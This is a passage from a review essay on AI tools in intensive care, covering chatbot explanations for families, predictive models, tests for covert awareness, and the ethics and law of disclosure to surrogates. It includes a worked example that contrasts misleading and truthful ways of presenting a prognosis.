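Doctors and nurses gave the chatbot's answers the same high ratings, but nurses were less comfortable with parents using it at the bedside (4 out of 6, against 5 for doctors). The study does not explain the difference. It may be because nurses spend more time at the bedside and would have to deal with any confusion.

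### Summaries and written explanations

Han, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework*, had a language model summarise 50 notes from a children's heart ICU. Doctors and parents both rated the summaries but disagreed about how helpful they were. Doctors were useful for judging accuracy and parents for judging readability, so a hospital that asks only its doctors to approve a summary could miss what makes it useful to a family.

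AI-drafted explanations may work better if a doctor revises them before they go to relatives. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* reports on AI-drafted explanations of end-of-life care in an ICU. The study used invented scenarios at a single centre, so its higher ratings do not show that real families understood more or were happier with their decisions.

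The questions used to test a system also affect the result. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An evaluation of DeepSeek and healthcare professionals' Q&A capabilities*, compared answers from the DeepSeek language model with clinicians' answers to 30 questions typical of ICU families, written by two experienced ICU clinicians. Real relatives may ask vaguer questions, such as "Is she any better than yesterday?", or leave out a fact that would change the answer. A chatbot that does well on clinicians' questions may therefore do worse on relatives' questions.

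Reviewers would also have to compare a summary of a family meeting with a recording of the meeting, because the patient's chart does not show what the doctor told the family. For example, the doctor might say that recovery is "possible but unlikely", and the summary might say only that it is "possible". The summary would agree with the chart but still leave the family too hopeful. A good summary could help a relative who misheard the doctor or missed the meeting, but it would do less for one who had understood the doctor and disagreed.

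### What parents think of AI predictions

*Parents' Perspectives on the Use and Development of Predictive AI in Neonatology* (Schuitmaker, Reuvers and colleagues, 2026) is based on three focus groups with 18 Dutch parents whose babies had been in intensive care. The groups discussed an early warning of sepsis and an EEG-based forecast of a premature baby's later development. None of the parents had to make a decision based on either prediction.

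The parents mostly welcomed the sepsis warning, which they hoped would lead to earlier treatment and fewer unnecessary antibiotics. They had more doubts about the long-term forecast, because they thought a child's development also depends on upbringing and support, which a model could not account for. One parent feared "a living loss", meaning grief for a future disability that might never occur. Some would rather not have the forecast, but others saw value in it if it could guide treatment.

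Parents also feared that doctors would listen to the software instead of them, and first-time parents feared that they would stop trusting their own instincts. One parent had sensed that something was wrong with their child when no monitor alarm had sounded, and the child turned out to have pneumonia. Some parents, however, thought that AI could support them by confirming a worry that staff had dismissed. Most parents wanted to know when staff were using AI and what it had predicted.

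Relatives of adults probably share the worry about losing influence. If a wife has seen her unconscious husband squeeze her hand, staff may give more weight to a negative EEG test than to her account. The squeeze could be a reflex, but the test misses many patients who can follow commands, so her observation is a reason to examine him again.

The parents' reluctance to hear long-term forecasts may apply less to surrogates for patients in a coma, who may have to decide about life support within days and so have a more immediate use for a forecast. The Dutch group was also unusual in that 16 of the 18 parents were mothers, half had a master's degree, and a patient organisation had recruited them.

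Studies of other groups provide weaker evidence. Hunter, Kakarla and Kumar surveyed parents of critically ill children and found them fairly open to health care chatbots, with a median rating of 4 out of 6, but the survey did not cover predictions about their child. Shamsi, Namnabati and colleagues (2026), in *Between Hope and Skepticism*, interviewed 20 parents of children with long-term illnesses such as diabetes and asthma in rural Iran. Like the Dutch parents, they were sceptical about AI making decisions by itself. Their hopes for AI are less relevant to intensive care, because they wanted it to make up for a lack of nearby specialists.

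In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, a survey of about 13,500 patients, 44% trusted AI to give accurate information about their diagnosis, and about 49% were confident that it would improve health care. These patients were well enough to fill in a questionnaire about their own care. Someone deciding whether a parent should stay on life support might want much more certainty, so the 44% is not a reliable estimate of surrogates' trust.

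### Harms observed and harms feared

In these studies, the observed errors in AI text for families were minor. Hunter and colleagues corrected any errors with the parents straight after each conversation. This protected the parents, but the study therefore could not show what happens when nobody corrects an error.

Fluent but wrong text could still do more serious harm, because clear writing makes errors easier to believe. If the text says that a patient's blood pressure drug is for an infection, a doctor can check the chart, but the patient's father may not know the drug's real purpose and may conclude that the team has hidden an infection from him.

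A chatbot's answers could also conflict with what the medical team says, though these studies did not observe this. The risk may be greater with a public chatbot that has no access to the patient's records. A relative who has misunderstood the doctor will give it wrong information and may get a confident answer based on the mistake. However, families already search online. Hunter and colleagues cite earlier research in which such searches doubled parents' anxiety, so a chatbot with access to the right records could be an improvement. They hope parents will use it to prepare questions for the medical team, but say that later studies should check whether it gives false reassurance or leads parents to talk to staff less.

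A wrong forecast can cause false hope or despair, and either can affect a surrogate's decision about life support. A general chatbot's answer about a patient's prospects needs particular caution, because a chatbot that explains medical notes accurately may still be unable to predict recovery.

Many relatives are poorly placed to cope with a misleading forecast. In *Relationship between decision regret, anxiety, and depression in surrogate decision-makers*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) followed 227 surrogates in Shanghai whose relatives had a prolonged disorder of consciousness. After one month, 94% of the surrogates had significant anxiety symptoms, and after six months 56% did. The share with high levels of regret about a decision rose from 23% at one month to 34% at three, then fell to 18% at six. AI played no part in this distress, but a study that questions relatives just after they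 use a chatbot would miss regret that develops later, so researchers should follow them for at least three months.

The studies by Hunter et al., Kiker et al. and Kazi et al. included only English-speaking relatives, so they provide little evidence about families who need an interpreter. A language model can write in many languages, but it may be accurate in English and not in Vietnamese, and a doctor who cannot read Vietnamese cannot check the text.

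Translation would not remove every difference between families. Even among the English speakers in the brain injury study, the odds of disagreeing with the doctor were about three times as high for relatives from minority racial groups as for White relatives. Families also differ in their use of chatbots. In the survey by Hunter, Kakarla and Kumar, the odds of already using one were 2.5 times as high for fathers as for mothers, and 3.8 times as high for higher-income parents as for other parents. Both estimates are imprecise, with confidence intervals starting at 1.1. If a hospital only tells families that a chatbot is available, the parents who use it may be those who already find information most easily.

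## What patients and families should be told

Most of the Dutch parents wanted to be told both that AI was being used and what it predicted. A hospital can disclose one without the other, for example by telling families that it has an early warning system but not giving them the scores. It also has to decide whether to share the result of an uncertain test for hidden awareness, and whether to tell a family that an alert was missed, wrong or overridden. A good argument about one of these four questions may not apply to the others.

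### Whether to say that AI is in use

Respect for patients is the first reason to tell them about AI. American consent law requires doctors to disclose whatever a reasonable patient would consider material to a decision about care. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) presents evidence from Mello and colleagues that the use of AI may meet this test. In surveys they cite, 60% of American adults said they would be uncomfortable with a doctor relying on AI, and 63% said it was "very true" that they would want to know if it was used.

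Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, rejects a general duty to tell patients about AI use. Findley and colleagues had argued that AI use is material because many patients would decide differently if they knew about it. Hatherley replies that people's reluctance to follow software does not show that they would refuse advice from a doctor who had used it. He adds that patients' reactions alone cannot create a duty. For example, many patients in a homophobic society might refuse a gay doctor, but the doctor would have no duty to reveal his sexuality.

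Hatherley also argues, less convincingly, that aversion to algorithms is irrational, so a reasonable patient would not share it. The first Epic sepsis model missed two-thirds of cases in an independent test, so a patient would have had good reason to distrust it.

Another of his replies uses the legal scholar Glenn Cohen's comparison with doctors, who draw on half-remembered lectures, journal articles and their last 30 patients without anyone expecting them to list these influences. The comparison works for an alert that prompts a nurse to look at the patient, but less well for a forecast of one patient's recovery, because a relative may give a specific number more weight than a doctor's general impression.

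Ploug and Holm argue that patients have a right to refuse AI in diagnosis and treatment planning, a right they can exercise only if they know AI is being used. Hatherley replies that hospitals would then have to run parallel services without AI. Intensive care units could hardly honour such a right. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, note that patients and clinicians usually cannot opt out of sepsis warnings built into the record system.

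Hatherley also worries, as do Spector-Bagdady and London, that hospitals could use disclosure to excuse poor software. Telling patients about a tool does not make it acceptable if the hospital has no good evidence that it works. Consent forms are already so long that patients rarely read or understand them, and the only alternative to signing is to go elsewhere. A family that has followed an ambulance to the hospital does not have that option. The Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care* reports that Mello and colleagues also caution that disclosing every tool could overwhelm patients and erode trust.

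These replies refute a universal duty to announce each tool, but not the argument that AI's role is material to patients, and should be disclosed, when it shapes a decision. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* similarly recommends plain-language disclosure of a patient-specific risk estimate, but not necessarily of software that corrects the grammar in text a clinician has approved. For background monitoring, a unit can describe the software in the leaflet that explains the ventilator and the pumps. Staff should also answer truthfully if a relative asks about it.

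### Whether to share the prediction

A surrogate needs to know the facts behind a doctor's recommendation. If the doctor relied on a model but reports only the conclusion, the surrogate will not know to ask how often the model is wrong.

The surrogate also needs to know which outcomes the model classes as recovery. Hatherley discusses the objection that software can contain values a patient does not share, as with one cancer program that favoured treatments that prolong life over those that preserve its quality. He replies that a doctor who knows about these values can allow for them in the conversation. In coma care, many models class survival with severe disability as a poor outcome, although some patients would accept such a life. The doctor can allow for this only by explaining it to the surrogate, so Hatherley's reply is a reason to share the details of a forecast.

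The main argument for holding back is that a forecast can create false certainty. Picon-Trevisanuto, de Lacerda-Pereira and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond prognosis* that people in a crisis can give a forecast more authority than it deserves. A forecast estimates survival and function but cannot show what their future life would mean to the patient. They cite research in which many people with severe disabilities reported better well-being than outsiders expected. That research can include only people able to report their well-being, so it provides little evidence about survivors with the most severe brain injuries.

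A bare number can make a forecast seem more certain than it is. That is a good reason not to give a family one without explanation, but a doctor's own forecast carries the same risk. Withholding the model's forecast would only hide from the family one source of the doctor's opinion.

The distress a prediction may cause is a stronger reason to withhold it when the family has no decision to make. If an early warning score puts the risk of deterioration today at 14%, a nurse should examine the patient, but relaying each such score to relatives would worry them without helping them decide anything. The case for withholding a forecast of recovery is weaker when it may affect decisions about life support. A surrogate who would rather not hear numbers can still hear what the doctors expect and how sure they are.

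### Whether to share an uncertain test for hidden awareness

Tests for hidden awareness are still mainly research methods, so a hospital may have a result that nobody has fully validated. *Ethical Considerations in Clinical Trials for Disorders of Consciousness* makes a strong case for sharing the result, with counselling, because it may affect judgements about awareness, recovery and treatment, and withholding it could conflict with autonomy and transparency. The paper also acknowledges that disclosure could compromise the study, confuse the family, or create false hope or false despair.

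*Ethics of neuroimaging after serious brain injury* describes four conditions for sharing an individual research result. Sharing it must not seriously undermine the study, the result must be informative and reasonably reliable, the likely benefits must outweigh the harms, and the participant must consent to hear it.

A negative result may not meet the requirement to be informative, because the test misses so many patients who can follow commands. But if researchers share only positive results, a family that hears nothing will guess that the test was negative and may conclude that the patient is unaware. It is better to agree before the test whether the family will receive the result, positive or negative.

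Positive results also need care because they can be false. In a 2026 preprint, *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues rebuilt ten published EEG analyses and ran them on recordings from patients who had received no commands. Three of the ten classed 14% to 23% of patients as positive. The other seven, including the Columbia team's method, classed at most 6.9% as positive.

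In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, a positive result meant an 84% chance that the patient could follow commands if the false positive rate was 5%. If the false positive rate were 23%, the chance would be 52%. The rebuilt analyses may differ from the originals, and one of the three was a criterion for entering training rather than a final diagnosis. Even so, researchers who don't know how often their method gives a positive result when no command was given are not ready to tell a family that the patient is aware.

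Relatives weigh and interpret what they are told. For *Family caregivers’ sense-making of the results of functional neurodiagnostics*, Cruse, Ragazinskaite and colleagues (2024) interviewed four relatives of patients with long-lasting disorders of consciousness. These relatives gave brain tests special weight because nobody could otherwise tell them what the patient was experiencing. In three earlier interview studies, with 28 relatives in all, some accepted results that fitted their beliefs and explained away inconclusive ones, for instance by suggesting that the patient had moved too much.

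This suggests that a negative result does not always cause despair, though a relative who had already lost hope might accept such a result too readily. All these patients had long-lasting conditions, but a surrogate in intensive care may have only days to take in a result and might react differently.

The arguments for sharing a result still hold if the family has agreed to hear it and staff can explain its error rate. Families in Cruse and colleagues' study received a written report as well as a meeting. Providing both is a sensible minimum, since some participants in an earlier study did not remember hearing their results.

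### Whether to say that an alert was missed, wrong or overridden

The ten-bed unit in the earlier example had 98 false alerts in 100 days. If nurses phoned a relative about each one, they would make a needless call almost every day, and relatives would soon stop taking the calls seriously.

Telling patients and families that AI was involved matters when a patient was harmed or treated unnecessarily. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* argues that patients who know AI contributed to their scan can ask informed questions, seek a second opinion and report errors that nobody else would notice. In intensive care, a wife who sat by the bed all night may know that nobody came after an alert, even though the chart shows that someone acknowledged it.

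The case for holding back is that hindsight can make a dismissed alert look like an obvious warning, and staff may fear the blame.

Clinicians should tell the family about an earlier alert and explain its context, because hindsight can make the alert seem more conclusive than it was. A fair account might be that the alert appeared at 2:10, the nurse examined the patient and found no change, about six in seven such alerts are false, and his blood pressure fell at 5:00. The family should hear about a harmful delay whether a person or a program caused it, so no special rule is needed for AI.

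Doctors usually don't need to mention an alert they overrode if the patient came to no harm, just as they don't report every diagnosis they considered and rejected. But when a doctor overrides a model's forecast of recovery and the choice concerns life support, the doctor should tell the surrogate about the disagreement and explain why they think the model is wrong, because the disagreement is itself evidence that the outlook is uncertain. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma describe disagreement between a clinician and an AI system as a particularly thorny problem in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*.

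### Consent when the patient cannot give it

Telling someone about AI is different from asking permission to use it. The surgical review separates three things that people call consent to AI: agreeing to a treatment, knowing what part AI played in the advice, and allowing the use of personal data.

Relatives do not have to approve each monitor in either the American system, where the surrogate usually consents to treatment, or the British one, where the clinician usually decides. In an emergency, staff have to start treatment before asking for consent. Background software that a hospital has properly tested therefore does not need separate signed consent. Staff still need to tell the surrogate about AI that influences a major decision, because otherwise the surrogate would accept or refuse treatment without knowing an important reason for the advice.

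An experimental test needs separate permission. A comatose patient cannot meet the fourth condition for sharing research results, so the researchers have to ask the next of kin. They should ask what the patient would have wanted to know and share, and what the relative wants to hear.

Patients who pass a test for hidden awareness might one day make their own treatment decisions. In *Can she hear me?*, the palliative care specialist Alice Hawkins cites a review by Istace, which points out that current methods mostly allow only yes-or-no answers and that these patients tire easily. Few will be able to discuss risks and alternatives well enough to give informed consent. Staff could still ask them simpler questions, such as whether they are in pain.

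### What the law requires

American consent law predates AI, and few court cases have tested how it applies to AI. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), the legal scholar Sara Gerke says consent law does not necessarily require disclosure of AI in most cases. California and Texas have added specific rules.

California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) applies when a health facility or doctor's office uses generative AI to produce a message about a patient's clinical information. The message must include a disclaimer and tell the patient how to reach a human. The law does not cover AI monitoring. It also exempts messages that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed, so an AI-drafted explanation that a doctor has checked needs no disclaimer.

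The bill defines generative AI as AI that can generate synthetic content such as text, images or audio (Medical Board of California, 2024), so the rule does not cover a risk score on a nurse's screen. The disclaimer has to inform "the patient", so it is unclear whether the rule covers a chatbot's answer to a comatose patient's daughter.

Texas has two broader rules. Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires a notice if a provider uses AI "in relation to" a health care service or treatment. The notice must go to the patient or their personal representative by the first day of the service, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. This is therefore the only one of these American rules that plainly provides for unconscious patients.

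It is less certain whether the Texas disclosure duty covers a score that runs in the background of the patient's record. The required notice tells people that they are interacting with an AI system, but nobody at the bedside interacts with such a score. Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* says the duty applies when the patient interacts with AI. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients* says it covers AI used in relation to any health care service. The second reading better fits the wording that triggers the duty, and a hospital that gives the notice is safe under either reading.

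The notice does not have to include the software's name, prediction or error rate, and a hospital can provide it through a web link. A family could receive a notice that meets the legal requirements and learn almost nothing from it. Only the attorney general can sue, and must first allow 60 days to correct the problem. Penalties start at $10,000 for a violation the court considers correctable.

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188* (2025) requires individual practitioners who use AI for diagnosis, including treatment recommendations based on a patient's record, to disclose this to their patients. A sepsis alert probably counts because it suggests a diagnosis, but a general deterioration risk score might not. The bill's disclosure section does not mention representatives, though a surrogate who receives the patient's other medical information could reasonably expect to be told about the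 AI too.

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires manufacturers to ensure that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless that is obvious. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* reports that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The duty covers a hospital chatbot that a relative uses, but not a score calculated in the background.

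Articles 26 and 86 of the EU AI Act add duties to inform people and explain decisions, but only for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. That list includes emergency patient triage but not intensive care monitoring. Most AI medical devices are high-risk under a different part of the Act, so these two duties do not apply to them.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to meaningful information about significant decisions that are fully automated. A score that a doctor weighs with other evidence is usually not such a decision. But the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can count as a fully automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same argument might apply to a hospital whose doctors routinely followed a model's forecast.

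Member states can go further. According to the gynaecology review, Article 7 of Italy's Law 132/2025 requires disclosure whenever AI is used in a patient's care.

| Rule | Covers a background monitoring score? | Provides for a patient who lacks capacity? |
|---|---|---|
| California, AI-written messages | No | Refers only to the patient |
| Texas, notice of AI in care | Probably | Yes, through the personal representative |
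| Texas, AI used for diagnosis | If it suggests a diagnosis or treatment | Refers only to patients |
| AI Act, Article 50 | No | Covers relatives who use an AI system themselves |
| AI Act, Articles 26 and 86 | Not in intensive care | National law decides who acts for the patient |
| GDPR, automated decisions | Usually not | National law decides who acts for the patient |
| Italy, Law 132/2025 | Yes | National law decides who acts for the patient |

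None of the rules that may cover a background score requires a hospital to share the prediction, give its error rate or report an overridden alert. Whether families receive this information depends on general medical law and on what doctors think they have a duty to disclose.

### One conversation, told honestly and misleadingly

Suppose a man has been in a coma for seven days after a cardiac arrest, and his wife is his surrogate. A model estimates that he has a 5% chance of recovering with at most a moderate disability. An EEG test for hidden awareness is negative. Dr Shah thinks he will not recover. Dr Lowe thinks it is too early to tell, because sedatives may still be affecting him.

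The hospital has checked the model against 120 earlier patients with similar forecasts. Six of them (5%) recovered. But doctors withdrew life support from 70 of the 120, and all 70 died. The six who recovered were 12% of the 50 whose treatment continued. The 5% figure is right only if none of the 70 could have recovered with continued treatment. If their prospects were the same as those of the other 50, the true figure is about 12%. That estimate is also uncertain because it is based on only 50 patients, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 24%.

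| Topic | Misleading version | Truthful version |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast | "The computer gives him a 95% chance of never waking up." | "We used a computer model. Among 120 earlier patients with forecasts like his, six recovered well enough to have at most a moderate disability. Doctors stopped treatment for 70 of the others, so the real chance may be higher, perhaps 12 in 100 or more." |
| The awareness test | "The brain test shows that he isn't aware of anything." | "The test found no sign that he was following instructions. It misses more than half of the patients who can, so he may still be able to hear us." |
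| The doctors' views | "The team agrees that there is no hope." | "We disagree. Dr Shah does not expect him to recover. Dr Lowe thinks the sedatives may still be affecting him. Another examination next week should help." |
| The next step | "We need your decision today." | "We will repeat the examination and the EEG on Monday and meet you on Tuesday at two. You don't have to decide before then. Today we'd like to hear what he would want if he suddenly got worse." |

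The arithmetic is correct, but the forecast is misleading because the model did not predict whether he would wake up. The 95% includes people who wake with a severe disability, and his wife may know whether he would accept living with one.

She might also treat the negative awareness test as an independent reason to expect the worst. If the model had already used his EEG, both results might be based partly on the same information. The doctors should not lower the 5% further because of the test unless someone has studied the model and the test together.

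Waiting until Tuesday is medically justified, because signs of a poor outcome were more reliable in the second week in the German study. Before the wife leaves, the doctors can ask her what she thinks each of them expects. Her answer would show whether she has misunderstood them or disagrees with them.

Clinicians who give a family a date for a decision should also explain what will change after it. Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster, retells a New York Times report about Tabitha Williams, whose 30-year-old husband Aaron had a cardiac arrest in October 2024. Eleven days later, a palliative care doctor advised her to set a limit beyond which she would not insist on aggressive treatment. According to the report, the doctor did not tell her directly that a chance to let Aaron die quickly was about to pass. He still depended on a ventilator, which staff could switch off. Once he had a feeding tube,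 letting him die would mean withdrawing food and water, which many families find much harder.

Aaron later opened his eyes, and doctors told Tabitha that he could not think or feel anything. None of them mentioned hidden awareness, which she discovered by reading about the study by Bodien and colleagues. The doctors may have been right about Aaron, but a bedside examination could not justify their certainty.

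### Speaking where the patient may hear

One patient failed an MRI test of command-following but later recovered enough to say she had understood the task and tried to do it. Hawkins uses this case to argue that staff should presume every such patient is conscious, whatever the test shows. She draws on Matthew Braddock's idea of "precautionary personhood", that it is worse to treat a conscious person as absent than an unconscious person as present.

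*Incoherence in the Brain Death Guideline Regarding Brain Blood Flow Testing* describes the case of Zack Dunlap, whom doctors had declared brain-dead. He later recalled hearing a doctor tell his parents that he was brain-dead, and being angry that he could not show he was aware. The paper uses his case to criticise the guideline for diagnosing brain death. One man's memory does not show how often unresponsive patients hear such conversations.

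The precaution is worth taking even if few patients can hear, because it takes little effort. Staff can introduce themselves, tell the patient where they are and explain what they are about to do. They can discuss the forecast and possibly withdrawing life support in another room. They should explain to relatives why they speak to the patient, because relatives may otherwise think that staff have seen signs of awareness and not reported them.

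Relatives can also miss signs that are present. Yan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Perception of diagnosis by family caregivers in severe brain injury patients*, asked 101 relatives in China to describe the patient's level of consciousness. Only 57 gave an answer that matched the standard bedside examination, while 35 underestimated the level and 7 overestimated it. Of the 36 relatives who answered about a minimally conscious patient, 22 thought the patient was unaware. Staff can correct this by showing relatives the movement that counts as a sign and explaining why it is not a reflex. This would also work in intensive care, although most of these patients had already left it.

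### Pain and suffering

Families often ask whether the patient is in pain. In 1994, an American task force concluded that patients in a persistent vegetative state were unaware and could not feel pain. Hawkins considers that too certain, because bedside examinations often misclassify patients and researchers do not agree on which parts of the brain are needed to feel pain. A negative awareness test does not rule out pain either.

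Staff can truthfully tell relatives that they cannot be sure whether the patient feels pain, and that they will treat pain as if the patient could feel it. Hawkins recommends that doctors strongly consider pain relief for all patients with disorders of consciousness. However, some painkillers and sedatives reduce alertness, which can slow rehabilitation and hide signs of recovery. Staff should explain this trade-off to relatives and review the doses regularly.

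Hawkins thinks patients may also suffer from fear, or from knowing what has happened to them. Healthy people cope with distressing thoughts partly through distraction, which an unresponsive patient cannot seek. Nobody has measured this kind of suffering in patients who cannot communicate, so doctors should present it as a possibility. That possibility is still a reason to offer music, familiar voices and a comfortable room.

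A positive test for hidden awareness may give families reasons both to continue treatment and to stop it. The patient is more likely to recover, but also more likely to be experiencing their condition, and some patients would not have wanted to live that way. According to Hawkins, about 60% of patients with hidden awareness do not recover even partial independence, and 15% to 30% never regain consciousness. A surrogate who hears only that the test was positive might assume a much better outlook.

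She adds that professional guidance on how to discuss these results with surrogates is lacking. Some relatives may find it unbearable that the patient could be conscious, while others may find that this possibility makes their visits more meaningful. Before running the test, a doctor can ask the family what the result would mean to them.

### What to tell a patient who recovers

A patient who can make decisions again is entitled to the information that staff gave the surrogate. That includes the forecast, the test results and any discussion of stopping treatment.

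Learning that withdrawal of life support was discussed can distress a patient who is still weak. A man who hears that his wife nearly agreed to it may feel that she gave up on him. This is a reason to choose the moment carefully, but not to keep the discussion secret, because he may later read about it in his records with nobody there to explain. Staff can ask how much he wants to know. They should also tell him what forecast the doctors gave his wife, since she had to base her decision on it.

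Staff should also ask what he remembers. If he heard the commands and tried to follow them, the hospital has learned that its test missed an aware patient. If his wife enrolled him in research, the researchers should tell him and ask whether they may keep using his data.

He may also ask how the model could have been so wrong. If a 5% forecast is correct, about one in 20 such patients will recover, so his recovery does not prove that the model was wrong.
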